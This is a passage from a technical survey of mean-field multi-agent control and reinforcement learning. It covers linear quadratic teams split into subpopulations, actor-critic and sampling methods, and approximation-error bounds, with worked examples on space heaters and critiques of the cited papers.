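Arabneydi and Mahajan compare this to the parallel-axis theorem in mechanics, which splits a body's moment of inertia into a part for its centre of mass and a part for the distribution of mass around it.

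The team's problem now separates into K deviation problems, one for each subpopulation, and one problem for the means. No deviation affects a mean or another agent's deviation, or shares a cost term with either. The joint Q-function is therefore a sum of smaller Q-functions, one for each agent's deviation and one for the means. Coupling prevented this decomposition in the original coordinates.

The action deviations in a subpopulation must still sum to zero, so its agents cannot choose them independently. Ignoring this constraint can only lower the optimal cost. But the unconstrained solution multiplies every state deviation in a subpopulation by the same matrix. Since the state deviations sum to zero, the resulting action deviations do too, so the constraint does not raise the optimal cost.

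### The optimal control law

Each of the K + 1 problems is an ordinary linear quadratic regulator. The expected future cost is a quadratic function xᵀMx, plus a constant due to noise, and the matrix M can be computed backwards from the last time step. If M′ is the matrix for the next step, minimising uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀM′(Ax + Bu) over u gives

u = Lx, with L = −(R + BᵀM′B)⁻¹BᵀM′A.

Substituting this action back in gives the matrix for the current step,

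M = H + AᵀM′A − AᵀM′B(R + BᵀM′B)⁻¹BᵀM′A.

This recursion is the Riccati equation, and L is called the gain. The disturbances do not appear in the recursion. They raise the cost but do not change the best action, if they have mean zero and are independent across steps.

Solving the K deviation problems gives the gains L_k, and solving the mean problem gives a matrix whose rows for subpopulation k form L̄_k. Adding the two parts of the action gives the optimal law of Arabneydi and Mahajan:

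u_i = L_k(x_i − x̄_k) + L̄_k x̄.

The Riccati equation for subpopulation k has the dimension of one agent's state, and the equation for the means has the combined dimension of K such states. Neither dimension depends on n_k. For 140 heaters in two subpopulations, where each heater's state is its temperature, the direct method needs a 140 × 140 matrix, whereas the decomposition needs two numbers and one 2 × 2 matrix. An agent has to solve only two of the K + 1 equations, the one for its own subpopulation and the one for the means.

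To use this law, each agent must observe its own state and all K means, an arrangement called mean-field sharing. Decentralised control problems are usually hard, even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen constructed one in which a nonlinear strategy outperforms every linear one, because an agent can use its action to signal what it knows. Arabneydi and Mahajan avoid this difficulty by first solving the easier problem in which a single controller sees everything. No decentralised strategy can outperform that controller. Its optimal law for agent i uses only x_i and the means, so the agents can carry it out themselves and would gain nothing by signalling.

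The disturbances need not be Gaussian or independent across agents, so the result still holds when a heatwave warms all rooms at once. For convexity, each H_k must be positive semidefinite and each R_k positive definite, and the same must hold for the weights in the mean problem, after H̄ and R̄ are added. The optimum is then unique, which is why all agents in a subpopulation follow the same law. Exchangeability alone does not guarantee this, as the example of the two agents that had to choose different actions showed. Arabneydi and Aghdam had to impose a shared rule for finite states, but here it follows from the solution.

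### A worked example with one decision

In a simple example with two subpopulations, each agent makes one decision, and an agent in state x that applies control u moves to x + u. The team minimizes the sum of each subpopulation's average u², each subpopulation's average squared final state, and the squared difference between the two subpopulations' mean final states.

An agent's deviation contributes ũ² + (x̃ + ũ)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 2ũ + 2(x̃ + ũ) = 0, so

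ũ = −x̃/2.

For the means, let y_1 = x̄_1 + ū_1 and y_2 = x̄_2 + ū_2 be the final values. The cost is

ū_1² + ū_2² + y_1² + y_2² + (y_1 − y_2)².

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 3y_1 − y_2 = x̄_1 and 3y_2 − y_1 = x̄_2, so y_1 = (3x̄_1 + x̄_2)/8 and y_2 = (x̄_1 + 3x̄_2)/8. Subtracting the starting means gives

ū_1 = −(5/8)x̄_1 + (1/8)x̄_2 and ū_2 = (1/8)x̄_1 − (5/8)x̄_2.

Suppose that the means are 1 and −1, and that an agent in the first subpopulation is at 3. Its deviation from its subpopulation's mean is 2, which contributes −1 to its action. The means contribute −5/8 − 1/8 = −0.75. The agent's action is therefore −1.75, which moves it to 1.25. The mean of its subpopulation moves from 1 to 0.25, so the agent's deviation shrinks from 2 to 1.

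The deviation gain does not depend on the penalty for the gap between the means. Doubling that penalty would change how the subpopulation means move, but agents would still halve their distance from their own subpopulation's mean. The gains also do not depend on the number of agents, so they are the same for two agents per subpopulation as for two million.

### When some means are unobserved

Broadcasting every mean may require a lot of communication, so Arabneydi and Mahajan also study teams that observe only some of the means. The agents predict each missing mean by running its dynamics forward without noise from its expected starting value. They then apply the same law as before, using the predictions in place of the missing means. Since all agents can compute the same predictions, this needs no extra communication.

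The loss is easy to calculate in the worked example. Let the starting states be independent, with mean zero and variance v, and suppose that nobody observes x̄_2. The agents use 0 in its place. The mean action of the first subpopulation is then too low by x̄_2/8, and that of the second is too high by x̄_2/8. Inserting these errors into the cost gives an extra x̄_2²/8. Since x̄_2 has variance v/n_2, the expected loss is

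v/(8n_2).

The optimal total cost is slightly more than v. With 100 agents in the second subpopulation, the loss is 0.00125v, and with four it is about 0.031v. The size of the first subpopulation does not matter because the agents observe its mean.

The actions have errors of order 1/√n, where n is the size of the smallest subpopulation whose mean is unobserved, but the loss is only of order 1/n. A smooth cost is flat near its minimum, so a small error in the action raises the cost in proportion to the error's square. The 1/n rate is faster than the 1/√N that Carmona and Laurière cite for general problems with finitely many states. Arabneydi and Mahajan prove that the loss over T steps is O(T/n). They compare this with the earlier O(1/√n) result of Huang, Caines and Malhamé for teams with uncoupled dynamics.

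Unlike the exact result, the theorem requires the starting states and disturbances to be independent across agents and to have bounded variances. If a heatwave warms all the rooms together, the variance of their mean does not shrink to zero, and the loss need not vanish either. The matrices in the model must also stay fixed as the subpopulations grow.

The factor T arises because the proof adds T terms. Each is of order 1/n for a fixed horizon, but the terms can grow with the horizon. If a high mean state pushes every agent's next state higher, a small error in the predicted mean can grow from one step to the next. For infinite horizons, Arabneydi and Mahajan add a stability condition that rules out this growth, and obtain a loss of O(1/n) for both discounted and long-run average costs. The condition always holds when the agents' dynamics are uncoupled.

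Noisy observations of the means are harder to handle. If every subpopulation is large, the agents can ignore them and use the predictions, but Arabneydi and Mahajan leave the problem open for small subpopulations.

### A major agent is a subpopulation of one

Some systems contain an agent with a large influence on everyone else, such as a power station among thousands of heaters. Researchers call it a major agent and the others minor agents. Here, the major agent is a subpopulation of size one, so it needs no special theory. Its state equals its subpopulation's mean, so its deviation from that mean is always zero and one of the Riccati equations is not needed. Its optimal action is L̄_k x̄, and the minor agents use the same control law as before.

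Mean-field sharing now means that every agent sees the major agent's exact state. Hiding that state can cause a substantial loss, since the O(T/n) bound doesn't guarantee a small loss when n is 1. In the worked example, the loss from not observing a second subpopulation of one agent is v/8, however large the first subpopulation is. If every agent is major, the problem for the means is the original joint problem, so the decomposition doesn't simplify it.

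### Space heaters on a power grid

Arabneydi and Mahajan illustrate their method with demand response, in which a grid operator offsets fluctuations in renewable power by slightly changing the consumption of many devices. They simulate 140 space heaters, 40 of one type and 100 of another. Relative to a nominal temperature of 20 degrees, a room's next temperature is a times its current one, plus b times the extra heating u, plus noise. The first type has a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, and the second has a = 0.8 and b = 1.

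Each user has a desired temperature, drawn from a normal distribution centred on 20. The cost averages 2(x_i − desired)² + 50u_i² over all heaters and adds a penalty on the squared gap between the overall mean temperature and the operator's target. The weight of this penalty rises linearly to 30 over each control period. There is no target for the first 50 steps. The target is 21 degrees for the next 100 steps and 19 degrees for the last 100.

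The two types need separate means because they respond differently to heating. One unit of extra heating, held constant, eventually warms a room of the first type by 1.5/(1 − 0.5) = 3 degrees and a room of the second type by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 degrees. The second type needs less heating per degree, so it should be warmed more. If the final weights applied forever and the target were 21, the best steady state would warm the first subpopulation by 0.53 degrees on average and the second by 1.00. The overall mean would settle at 20.87, slightly below the target, because the cost function also penalizes heating.

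When agents have individual targets, the optimal law keeps the same gains but adds to each action a correction calculated backwards from future targets. The decomposition works only if the targets are split into means and deviations, just like the states. Arabneydi and Mahajan's law uses each agent's full target in the deviation part, so the corrections do not sum to zero and the mean target enters twice. This makes little difference in the heater example because the desired temperatures average about 20, which is the zero point in the model.

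The extension to weighted means has a similar flaw. Suppose agent i has weight λ_i in the mean and weight b_i on its own costs. For example, a transmitter closer to a base station interferes with it more strongly and so has a larger λ_i. The resulting deviations have a weighted average of zero only if λ_i²/b_i averages 1 over the subpopulation, a condition the theorem omits. For a counterexample, suppose every agent in a single subpopulation starts at 1, with λ_i = 1/2 and b_i = 1. The dynamics and individual costs are those of the worked example, and the team's cost also includes the square of the final weighted mean. The formula gives an action of −19/36, but the optimum is −20/36.

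### Learning the gains with K + 1 actor-critics

Computing the gains from Riccati equations requires the model's matrices. Luo and colleagues learn the gains without knowing the dynamics, for teams that minimise their long-run average cost. Their hierarchical natural actor-critic uses the same decomposition, with one learner for the deviations in each subpopulation and another for the means. Each learner's policy multiplies its state by a gain and adds Gaussian noise for exploration.

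In the critic step, the team runs its current policies for many time steps. At each step it converts the joint state into deviations and means, lets every learner choose its part of the action, adds the parts to get each u_i, and advances the real system. The exploration noise in the deviations should be centred by subtracting its average over the subpopulation. Luo and colleagues draw the noise independently for each agent without centring it, so its average, of order 1/√n_k, enters the mean action.

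Each learner also needs its own cost. The mean learner's cost is the team's cost with every agent's state and action replaced by the means of its subpopulation. The cost of deviation learner k is the team's actual cost minus its cost with only the agents of subpopulation k replaced in this way. For example, two agents at 3 and −1 have an average squared state of 5. Moving both to their mean gives 1, so the deviations account for 4. This calculation evaluates the cost at states that never occurred, so the method requires knowledge of the cost function, but not of the dynamics.

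From these data, each critic estimates the Q-function of its current policy by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate until successive values are consistent with the observed costs. In the linear quadratic case the Q-function is quadratic, so the critic only estimates its coefficients. A joint quadratic function of all 140 heaters' temperatures and actions has 39,340 coefficients, while the three separate learners estimate 3, 3 and 10.

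In the actor step, each learner moves its gain in the direction

L ← L − ηE, with E = (R + BᵀPB)L + BᵀPA,

where η is the step size and P is the matrix of the current policy's expected future cost. E is half the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient rescaled to remove the effect of how widely the states happen to vary. The critic's coefficients are enough to calculate E, so the learner never needs A or B themselves. E is zero exactly when L satisfies the formula for the optimal gain. In the deviation problem of the worked example, all the constants are 1 and E = 2L + 1. Starting from L = 0 with η = 1/4, the updates give −1/4, −3/8, −7/16 and so on, halving the distance to −1/2 each time.

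### What the convergence theorem requires

Luo and colleagues prove that the total cost C falls with every update and comes within ε of the optimum C* after more than

2M ln[(K + 1)(C₀ − C*)/ε]

actor updates, where C₀ is the starting cost. The constant M depends on the hardest of the K + 1 problems and on the step sizes. The convergence is linear, which means that each update removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error. Cutting the error by a further factor of ten takes about 4.6M more updates. This is not obvious, since the cost is not a convex function of the gains and gradient methods can get stuck on such functions. The proof relies on a property called gradient domination, which bounds the gap to the optimum by a constant times the squared size of the natural gradient. A policy with a vanishing gradient must therefore be optimal.

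The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The initial gains must already keep both the deviations and the means stable, and if the system is unknown, someone must first find such gains. The step sizes must be small, and the critic's error must stay below a bound proportional to ε. By the paper's estimate, the critic's squared error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulated steps, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as much data. The agents must observe all the means, and the division into subpopulations must be known and correct.

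Arabneydi and Mahajan average the agents' costs within each subpopulation, which gives a subpopulation of 10 the same weight as one of 10,000, whereas Luo and colleagues sum the costs, which makes a subpopulation's weight proportional to its size. If the costs in the worked example are summed over ten agents in each subpopulation and the penalty for the gap stays the same, the mean gains change from −5/8 and 1/8 to −23/44 and 1/44, because the gap matters less relative to the agents' own costs. The deviation gains don't change.

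The claim that the complexity is independent of the number of agents also depends on whether costs are summed. The analysis of the deviation learner uses the cost of one agent, but an error in the learned gain raises the summed cost about n_k times as much. Keeping the total error within a fixed ε therefore takes about 2M ln n_k more updates and a more accurate critic. If ε is the error per agent, the claim holds without this correction.

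Luo and colleagues state their algorithm for general problems, but outside the linear quadratic setting they assume the decoupling, meaning that each learner's Q-function depends only on its own coordinates or is well approximated by a function that does. The earlier cost that counts rooms above 25 °C violates this assumption. Deviations of 4 degrees around a mean of 22 °C added 2 to the cost, but around a mean of 30 °C they would add nothing, since all four rooms would already be too warm. Because the effect of the deviations depends on the mean, no sum of separate functions can represent this cost, and the theorem gives no guarantee for such problems.

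### Other ways to learn the gains

Instead of adjusting the gains directly, a team can learn the matrices of the model. Gagrani, Sudhakara and colleagues (2020), in *Thompson sampling for linear quadratic mean-field teams*, do this by Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a plausible model from a probability distribution over models and acts as if it were true. Regret is the extra cost compared with a team that knew the true matrices. When single-agent methods are applied to the joint system, regret grows polynomially with the number of agents. With K subpopulations, the expected regret of their method over T steps is of order K^1.5 √T, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the number of agents. Going from two subpopulations to eight multiplies this bound by eight.

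Most recent work assumes a single subpopulation. Carmona and Laurière analyse policy gradient methods for linear quadratic mean-field control with common noise. Their learner uses a simulator of either the mean-field limit or a finite population, and can estimate gradients without a model by perturbing the gains and comparing the costs. *Reinforcement Learning for Discrete-time LQG Mean Field Social Control Problems* (2025) also treats cooperative control with unknown dynamics. *Data-Driven Network LQG Mean Field Games with Heterogeneous Populations* (2026) allows several subpopulations, but its agents compete and each subpopulation is infinitely large. In that limit the means follow deterministic paths, so each agent faces an ordinary linear quadratic problem whose state combines its own state with all the means.

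Finite teams whose agents cannot observe any mean need different gains. Guo, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Strategies for Finite Population LQG Social Control*, study N identical agents that each know only their own history. The optimal linear law resembles that of Arabneydi and Mahajan, but it uses an agent's expected state in place of the observed mean, and N appears explicitly in the two Riccati equations. Their algorithm solves these equations by policy iteration, without a model of the dynamics. It evaluates the current gain, replaces it with the best response to that evaluation, and repeats. It first solves the equation for an agent's deviation from its expected state, then uses the result to solve the equation for the expected state. They prove that the successive estimates decrease monotonically to the correct solution, even for some cost matrices that are not positive semidefinite.

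The correction for finite N can matter in small teams. Suppose an agent's next state is x + u and the team's cost is the sum of the squared actions and the squared distances from the team's mean. At the last decision, the formula of Guo and colleagues gives a gain of −(N − 1)/(2N − 1) on an agent's deviation from its expected state. This is −1/3 for two agents and approaches −1/2 as the team grows. If the two agents start at independent random states with mean zero, using the limiting gain of −1/2 makes the cost of that decision 12.5% higher than necessary. With a hundred agents, the best gain is −0.497 and the difference in cost is negligible.

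## Cooperative agents in K subpopulations: how the error depends on group sizes

Subpopulation means are an exact summary only when dynamics are linear and costs quadratic. Counts are exact for any dynamics with finitely many states, but there are often far too many possible counts to plan with. A common alternative is the mean-field limit, which introduces an error by replacing the random counts with deterministic fractions. *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) bounds this error for teams with K subpopulations. A small subpopulation's contribution to the error depends on how the rewards and transitions respond to that subpopulation.

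### The model and its limit

Each agent has one of |S| states and chooses one of |A| actions. Let μ(x, k) be the fraction of all N agents that belong to subpopulation k and are in state x, and let ν(u, k) be the fraction that belong to subpopulation k and take action u. An agent of subpopulation k in state x that takes action u receives the reward r_k(x, u, μ, ν) and moves to state y with probability P_k(y | x, u, μ, ν). All members of subpopulation k follow the same rule π_k(u | x, μ) and sample their actions independently. The value of a policy is the expected discounted reward, averaged over all N agents.

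This form is more restrictive than interchangeability, though Mondal and colleagues present it as a consequence. Exchangeable agents may also respond to which actions occur in which states, which the separate distributions μ and ν do not determine. The form also requires that r_k and P_k not change with N, which excludes the radios that share a channel.

In the mean-field limit every subpopulation is infinitely large, and the fractions follow deterministic equations:

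ν_t(u, k) = Σ_x μ_t(x, k) π_k(u | x, μ_t),

μ_{t+1}(y, k) = Σ_x Σ_u μ_t(x, k) π_k(u | x, μ_t) P_k(y | x, u, μ_t, ν_t).

Suppose 30% of all machines are window units in warm rooms, and each of these runs with probability 0.8. In the limit, exactly 24% of all machines are window units running in warm rooms. In a finite team, the share fluctuates around 24%. The theorems compare a policy's value in the finite team with its value in the limit.

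### How the error builds up

The proof uses the fact that agents choose their actions independently given the current states, and that their next states are independent given the states and actions. Suppose n agents fall independently into m categories, and agent i lands in category c with probability p_ic. The variance of the count in category c is at most Σ_i p_ic, so the count's expected absolute error from its mean is at most the square root of that sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the m square roots add up to at most √(mn). For 100 machines that each toss a fair coin, this bound is 14.1, while the true total expected error is about 8.0.

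Applying this to the actions in each subpopulation, adding up and dividing by N shows that ν differs from its predicted value by at most √|A| e on average, where

e = (1/N) Σ_k √n_k.

The argument then uses an intermediate system that copies the real team up to time t and takes one step by the deterministic equations. At time t + 1, its μ differs from the real team's on average by at most δ = (2 + L_P)(√|S| + √|A|) e, where L_P is the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities with respect to μ and ν. All distances between distributions are sums of absolute differences.

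The intermediate system and the limit both follow the deterministic equations for that last step, but they start it from different distributions. If these are a distance d_t apart, one step can increase the distance by a factor of at most

S_P = 1 + L_Q + L_P(2 + L_Q),

where L_Q is the Lipschitz constant of the policy with respect to μ. The 1 is the discrepancy itself, passed on from one step to the next. L_Q appears because agents choose differently when they see a different μ, and the last term because the transitions respond to both μ and ν. The expected distance between the real team and the limit therefore satisfies

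d_{t+1} ≤ δ + S_P d_t, with d₀ = 0,

which gives d_t ≤ δ(S_Pᵗ − 1)/(S_P − 1). A last intermediate system turns this into a difference in rewards, and the discounted sum over all steps gives the theorem. Its bound simplifies to

e/(1 − γ) × [C_R √|A| + γ(2 + L_P) S_R (√|S| + √|A|)/(1 − γS_P)],

provided that γS_P is below 1. If M_R is the largest absolute reward and L_R the Lipschitz constant of the rewards, then C_R = M_R + L_R and S_R = M_R(1 + L_Q) + L_R(2 + L_Q).

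The constants in the bound can be large. For N identical machines that don't affect one another, with two states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, the limit gives the finite team's value exactly, but the error bound is 523/√N. With 1,000 machines the bound is 16.5, although no policy can earn more than 10. The bound is loose because the proof adds up the absolute sizes of fluctuations whose average effect is zero.

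### Three bounds

The bound above assumes that rewards and transitions depend on fractions of the whole population. Mondal and colleagues also treat the case where both depend on fractions within each subpopulation, such as the share of window units that are running. The error is then of order Σ_k 1/√n_k.

In the third case, only the distribution over the whole population matters, as when every machine responds to the total number of machines running. The bound is then A(1/N) Σ_k √n_k + B/√N, with constants A and B. The second term is smaller because random errors in different subpopulations partly cancel when added. The first term remains because the subpopulations still have different transition probabilities and rules, so predicting the next overall distribution requires knowing how many agents of each kind are in each state.

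For N = 1,000, and without the constants that the cases share, the bounds are:

| Subpopulations | Fractions of the whole population | Fractions within subpopulations | Whole-population distribution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032A + 0.032B |
| 990 and 10 | 0.035 | 0.35 | 0.035A + 0.032B |
| two of 500 | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.045A + 0.032B |
| ten of 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10A + 0.032B |

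For a fixed number of subpopulations, equal sizes maximise the first bound, at √(K/N), and minimise the second, at K^1.5/√N. Splitting a subpopulation increases both bounds, which matters when deciding how finely to divide agents that are only roughly alike.

### When a small subpopulation matters

Suppose a team has 990 air conditioners and ten generators, and each generator runs independently with probability one half. On average, the number running differs from five by 1.23. If the team's penalty is the absolute gap between the running fraction of the ten generators and one half, its expected value is 0.123. In the mean-field limit, it is zero. If the penalty instead measures running generators as a fraction of all 1,000 machines, and takes the absolute gap between that fraction and its mean of 0.005, the expected penalty is 0.00123. This is a hundredth as large because the same fluctuation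 in the number of running generators is divided by 1,000 instead of ten.

Any fixed system can be written in either form, but moving from fractions within subpopulations to fractions of the whole can multiply the Lipschitz constants by as much as the largest N/n_k, here 100. Mondal and colleagues show this in an appendix, though their main text states the direction backwards. In practice, the choice depends on which form keeps the constants moderate. A few generators that keep the whole grid stable belong in the second column of the table, and ten air conditioners of an unusual make probably belong in the first.

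### The weak-coupling condition

The discounted sum converges only if γS_P is below 1, so the longer the horizon, the weaker the coupling must be. At γ = 0.99, S_P must be below 1.0101. Even if the policy ignores μ, so that L_Q is 0, this requires L_P to be below about 0.005, compared with about 0.056 at γ = 0.9. At the 0.005 limit, changing every agent's state and action moves μ and ν by 2 each but changes the probability of any next state by at most one percentage point. The policy must be nearly as insensitive to μ, since at γ = 0.99 L_Q must be below 0.0101 even if the transitions have no coupling.

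When the rewards and transitions depend on fractions within subpopulations, the condition also depends on K. The factor becomes 1 + KL_Q + KL_P(2 + KL_Q), so with ten subpopulations and γ = 0.99, L_P must be below about 0.0005.

The condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose each agent is in state 0 or 1, and its next state is 1 with probability 1/4 + m/2, where m is the current share of agents in state 1. A deviation of m from 1/2 halves at every step, so the error is of order 1/√N at any discount factor. But L_P is 0.5 and S_P is 2, so the theorem applies only if γ is below 0.5. The 1 in S_P assumes that each agent's current state fully carries over to the next step, whereas in this example the next state depends on the current one only through m.

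However, some condition is necessary. If the probability is instead 2m − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1, exactly half the agents start in state 1, and the reward is 2|m − 1/2|, then in the limit m stays at 1/2 and the value is zero. In a finite team, chance moves m away from 1/2 by about 0.5/√N, and every later step roughly doubles the deviation until all agents are in the same state. They stay there and earn a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum possible value of 100, the true value is about 94 for a thousand agents and still about 90 for a million, because a thousand times as many agents take only about five more steps to reach the same state.

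Later work replaces the weak-coupling condition with a slower rate. Motte and Pham (2022), in *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process*, study one exchangeable population and prove that the error is at most a constant times M_N^κ. Here M_N is the typical Wasserstein distance between N independent draws and the distribution they come from. It is of order 1/√N when there are finitely many states and actions, and N^(−1/d) when they form a continuous space of d ≥ 3 dimensions. The exponent is

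κ = min(1, |ln γ| / ln(2K_F)),

with κ = 1 if 2K_F is at most 1. K_F is a Lipschitz constant for the movement of one agent, with respect to its own state and action and the population's distribution. The theorem covers strong coupling because rewards are bounded: an error that grows exponentially stops mattering more once it reaches the largest possible difference in reward, and discounting reduces the weight of the steps after that.

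This helps little over long horizons. An agent that can remain in its current state has K_F of at least 1. With K_F = 1 and γ = 0.99, κ is 0.0145, and halving the bound takes more than 10⁴¹ times as many agents. At γ = 0.9, it takes about 9,000 times as many.

Motte and Pham strengthen the result in another way. They compare the best value in the limit with the best that N agents can achieve under any controls, including a different rule for every agent, whereas Mondal and colleagues compare values only for policies that are Lipschitz and shared within each subpopulation. Motte and Pham compare the two Bellman operators, which update an estimate of the value function by looking one step ahead, because following individual trajectories would not work here. Each operator shrinks the distance between any two estimates by the factor γ, so if the operators are close, their fixed points, which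 are the two optimal value functions, are also close. A near-optimal policy for the limit also gives a near-optimal policy for the finite team, with an additional loss of order M_N^κ.

Their theorem allows any fixed starting states, so it can also cover K subpopulations of fixed sizes if each agent's state includes a label that never changes. K_F is then at least 1, so κ is at most |ln γ|/ln 2. Mekkaoui and Pham (2026), in *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise*, give each agent i the label i/N and let the dynamics and rewards depend on it. K subpopulations are the case where this dependence is only on which of K blocks contains the label. Their bound has the same form, with extra terms for the difference between the N-agent dynamics and rewards and those of the limit. Over long horizons, both bounds still shrink too slowly as N grows to give a useful guarantee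 for realistic numbers of agents.

### Learning with one representative per subpopulation

Mondal and colleagues use a natural policy gradient algorithm to find a good policy for the limit. It simulates one representative agent for each subpopulation and computes μ from the deterministic equations, so the state is (x₁, …, x_K, μ). One simulated step takes time proportional to K instead of N. A vector Φ of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, determines the policy.

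The algorithm needs the advantage A(x, μ, u) of the representatives' joint action u, which is the Q-function minus its average under the current policy. It then fits a vector w that minimises the expected value of

[A(x, μ, u) − (1 − γ) wᵀ∇ log π(u | x, μ)]²,

where the gradient is taken with respect to Φ, and moves Φ by a small multiple of w. The representatives choose their actions independently, so log π(u | x, μ) is a sum of K separate terms. This prevents the complexity from growing exponentially with K.

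For the fit, the algorithm runs the simulation for a random number of steps, stopping after each with probability 1 − γ, and then estimates the advantage of the actions chosen at that point. To do this, it runs the simulation further and adds up the rewards. Depending on a coin toss, it treats this sum as an estimate of either the Q-function or its average. The estimated advantage is twice the sum in the first case and minus twice the sum in the second. The printed procedure mistakenly continues with the same actions in both cases, so the estimates average to zero for every action and the algorithm learns nothing. It should draw fresh actions when it estimates the average, and it should also include the reward of the first step, which the printed version leaves out.

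With a correct estimator and some regularity conditions on the policy, the algorithm comes within ε of the limiting problem's optimal value after on the order of ε⁻³ samples. A further error depends on how well the chosen parametrisation can represent the advantages, and does not shrink with more agents or samples. The guarantee is for the average value of all the policies the algorithm produces, not for the value of the last one.

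Mondal and colleagues set ε equal to the error of the mean-field approximation, since learning more accurately than that brings little benefit. This gives a sample complexity of order e⁻³ in each of the three cases, where e is the error bound for that case. Ignoring constants, subpopulations of 990 and 10 require about 24,000 samples under the first bound but only 24 under the second. The second case needs fewer samples only because its approximation error is ten times as large, so the algorithm aims for less accuracy. For a fixed ε, the number of samples does not depend on N.

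The sampler needs the transition probabilities and rewards of every subpopulation as inputs, so it plans with a known model. The actor-critic method of Luo and colleagues, by contrast, needs only the cost function. The main text reports no experiments, so it includes no measurement of how far the actual error lies below the bounds.

### Common noise

The proof by Mondal and colleagues requires next states to be independent given the current states and actions, and a heatwave violates this assumption. Suppose hot and cool days are equally likely, and each room is warm with probability 0.9 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cool one. On average half the rooms are warm, but in a large city the share on any given day is almost always close to 0.9 or 0.1.

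Motte and Pham include shared shocks by giving every agent two disturbances, one of its own and one common to all agents. In the limit, the mean field is the distribution of a single agent's state and action given the history of shared shocks. The argument with intermediate systems still works if the finite team and the limit receive the same shared shocks, because the agents are independent given those shocks.

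Common noise changes what the agents need to observe. Without it, a planner who knows the starting distribution can calculate all future mean fields in advance, so agents lose nothing in the limit by using a rule that depends only on the time and their own state. Common noise makes this calculation impossible. Suppose the city must reserve cooling capacity q, and its penalty is the squared difference between q and the share of warm rooms. If the planner can't see the share, the best choice is q = 0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.16 a day. A planner who sees the share can avoid the penalty. Motte and Pham therefore use policies that depend on the agent's own state, the current mean field and a private random number. The Bellman equation uses the whole distribution as its state and averages over the shocks that could change it. Carmona and Laurière include common noise in their general model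 for the same reason.

A heatwave changes the distributions of all subpopulations together. Agents that know how each subpopulation reacts may need to observe only one of them, provided it is large enough to show that there is a heatwave. In this example even 25 rooms are enough, because guessing that the day is hot when most of them are warm is wrong less than once in a million days.

### Observing a sample of the agents

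Observing a random sample of agents can also replace observing the whole population when there is no common noise, because the sampling error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size. Anand and Qu (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making*, use this for a single decision-maker responding to many local agents. Their algorithm learns a Q-function for a small system with k local agents, and the decision-maker then applies it to k agents chosen at random.

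Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the local agents act too. One global agent, such as a grid operator that sets a price, works with n local agents, such as heaters. A heater's next state depends on its own state and action and on the global state. The reward is the global agent's reward plus the average of the local agents' rewards. After learning the Q-function for k heaters, the global agent draws a new random sample of k heaters at every step and takes the best action for that sample. Each heater draws k − 1 others and acts as if the k of them were the whole population. If each heater has two states and two actions, learning for 100 heaters instead of 10,000 reduces the number of possible counts of heaters in each state-action pair by a factor of about a million.

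Anand and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this policy falls short of the optimal one by at most

(R/(1 − γ)²) √[((n − k + 1)/(2nk)) ln(c k^(|A| + 1/2))] + 4/√k,

where R bounds the reward and c depends on R, γ and the numbers of states and actions. For large n, the bound is of order 1/√k, up to a logarithm, and hardly depends on n. But it is large for realistic samples. With R = 1, γ = 0.9, and two states and two actions for every agent, k must be about 200,000 before the bound falls below 1, a tenth of the largest possible value. Setting k to the order of log n makes the learning time polylogarithmic in n, at the price of a gap that shrinks only like 1/√(log n). Experiments by Anand and colleagues show steady improvement as k approaches n.

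The guarantee relies on heaters affecting one another only through the global agent. It does not allow a penalty for running more than 60 machines at once, because that is not a sum of separate rewards. One of the paper's own motivating examples has the same problem. In it, traffic controllers earn a reward that rises with the total number of vehicles they release and collapses when the total exceeds a target. (Teams whose agents interact directly over a network need a different analysis.)

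Anand and colleagues represent subpopulations with a permanent label in each local agent's state. They state that, with k of order log n, their algorithm can handle on the order of log n/log log n subpopulations in polynomial time, while Mondal and colleagues can handle only a constant number. The second claim is too pessimistic when fractions of the whole population matter. In that case, Mondal and colleagues' error bound for groups of equal size is √(K/N), which tends to zero whenever K grows more slowly than N.

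A uniform sample can also miss a small subpopulation entirely. With 990 agents of one kind and ten of another, 100 randomly chosen agents include none of the ten about 35% of the time. This matters little if every agent counts equally in the reward, since the ten then contribute only 1% of the local part. If the ten counted for half of it, each of their rewards would need a weight of 50 relative to the population average, and R would grow accordingly.

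Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, study the same model with less communication. The global agent sees k local agents at each step, and each local agent sees only its own state and the global agent's. Their algorithm alternates between learning a good response for the global agent, with the local agents' shared rule fixed, and improving that rule, with the global agent's policy fixed. It accepts a change only if the estimated value rises by more than a set tolerance. All agents have the same reward, so accepted changes keep raising the same quantity, and the algorithm stops after at most about R√k/(1 − γ) rounds.

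The result is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of order 1/√k, again up to a logarithmic factor. With the numbers used above, ε falls below 1 only when k reaches about 8.4 million. An equilibrium is also a weaker target than the team's optimum. If two teammates earn 10 when both choose B, 1 when both choose A and nothing when they differ, both choosing A is an equilibrium because neither can gain by switching alone. In exchange, the method needs less information to choose actions, and the number of samples it needs grows only linearly with the number of local actions, which appears in the exponent of the 2024 method's sample count.

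## Mean-field Q-learning: one average action per neighbourhood, then one per type

So far the agents have formed a team with one objective. Traders or opposing armies do not share an objective, so each agent needs its own Q-function, which takes everybody's actions as input. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shortened this input by replacing the actions of an agent's neighbours with their average. Their method, mean-field Q-learning, works with finite populations and needs no model of the dynamics. Later work gave each subpopulation its own average. (The name is ambiguous. Carmona and Laurière use it for an algorithm for a central planner, whose Q-function takes the distribution of states in the whole population.)

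### From pairs to an average

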